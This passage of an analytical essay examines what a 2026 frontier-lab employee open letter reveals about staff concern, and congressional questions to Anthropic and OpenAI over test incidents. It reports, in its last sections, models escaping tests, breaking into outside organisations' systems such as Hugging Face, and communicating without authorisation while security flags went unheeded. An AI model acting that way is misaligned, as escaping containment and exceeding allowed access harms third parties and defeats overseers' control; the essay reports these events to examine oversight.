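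However, the number of signatures is only a minimum for how many staff share the letter's concerns. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a calculation that divided the signers by each company's headcount on LinkedIn, giving 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording, never seen the letter or feared the reaction. A worried Google DeepMind employee who mistook 1.9% for the share of worried colleagues would feel more alone than before.

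Signing this letter also took less courage than signing the first one. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many signers were therefore agreeing with their employer. Yet 267 of the first 1,134, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have worked for companies that had not endorsed the letter, or may have worried about people outside their company.

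The signers disagreed with one another too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments some of them left. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

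Mowshowitz praised the letter for letting people with such different views sign, and concluded that many employees were "terrified" of what might happen next. Some probably were, but the comments show that others were not, and the signatures can't show how many were in each group. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from models that break into other companies to the end of humanity. The broad wording attracted more than a thousand people but made each signature less informative.

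Executives could learn even less from the letter about any particular model. If 9.8% of a 16-person release team had signed, that would be one or two people, and either might think the next model was safe. A tester convinced that the model's safeguards were weak might have refused to sign because they distrusted government. The letter didn't cover test results or launch dates, so a company would still have to ask its own testers about those.

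Resigning in protest is a much greater sacrifice than signing an open letter, so it is better evidence of a strong belief. Fortune reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. But when a worried employee leaves, the company no longer has that person's judgement of its next model.

### Whether anyone had warned Anthropic

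Members of Congress have asked Anthropic whether its staff foresaw a problem before three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In their fourth question, they asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk of such an incident and, if so, what it had done about the warning and why that had not been enough.

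Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) listed the one about warnings among the questions the company had not fully answered, and set a new deadline of 15 September. An incomplete answer doesn't show that anyone gave a warning, and the company may find it hard to establish that nobody did. A formal report leaves a dated record, but a worry that one engineer mentioned to another may survive only in their memories.

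According to Casar's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI's report acknowledged that an internal team had noticed the company's models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated the significance of this. Casar (2026) wrote in a separate letter to Altman that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let the tests continue both times. If the team did not realise in May that the messages were dangerous, even a trusted, anonymous reporting line would not have helped, because nobody would have thought there was anything to report.
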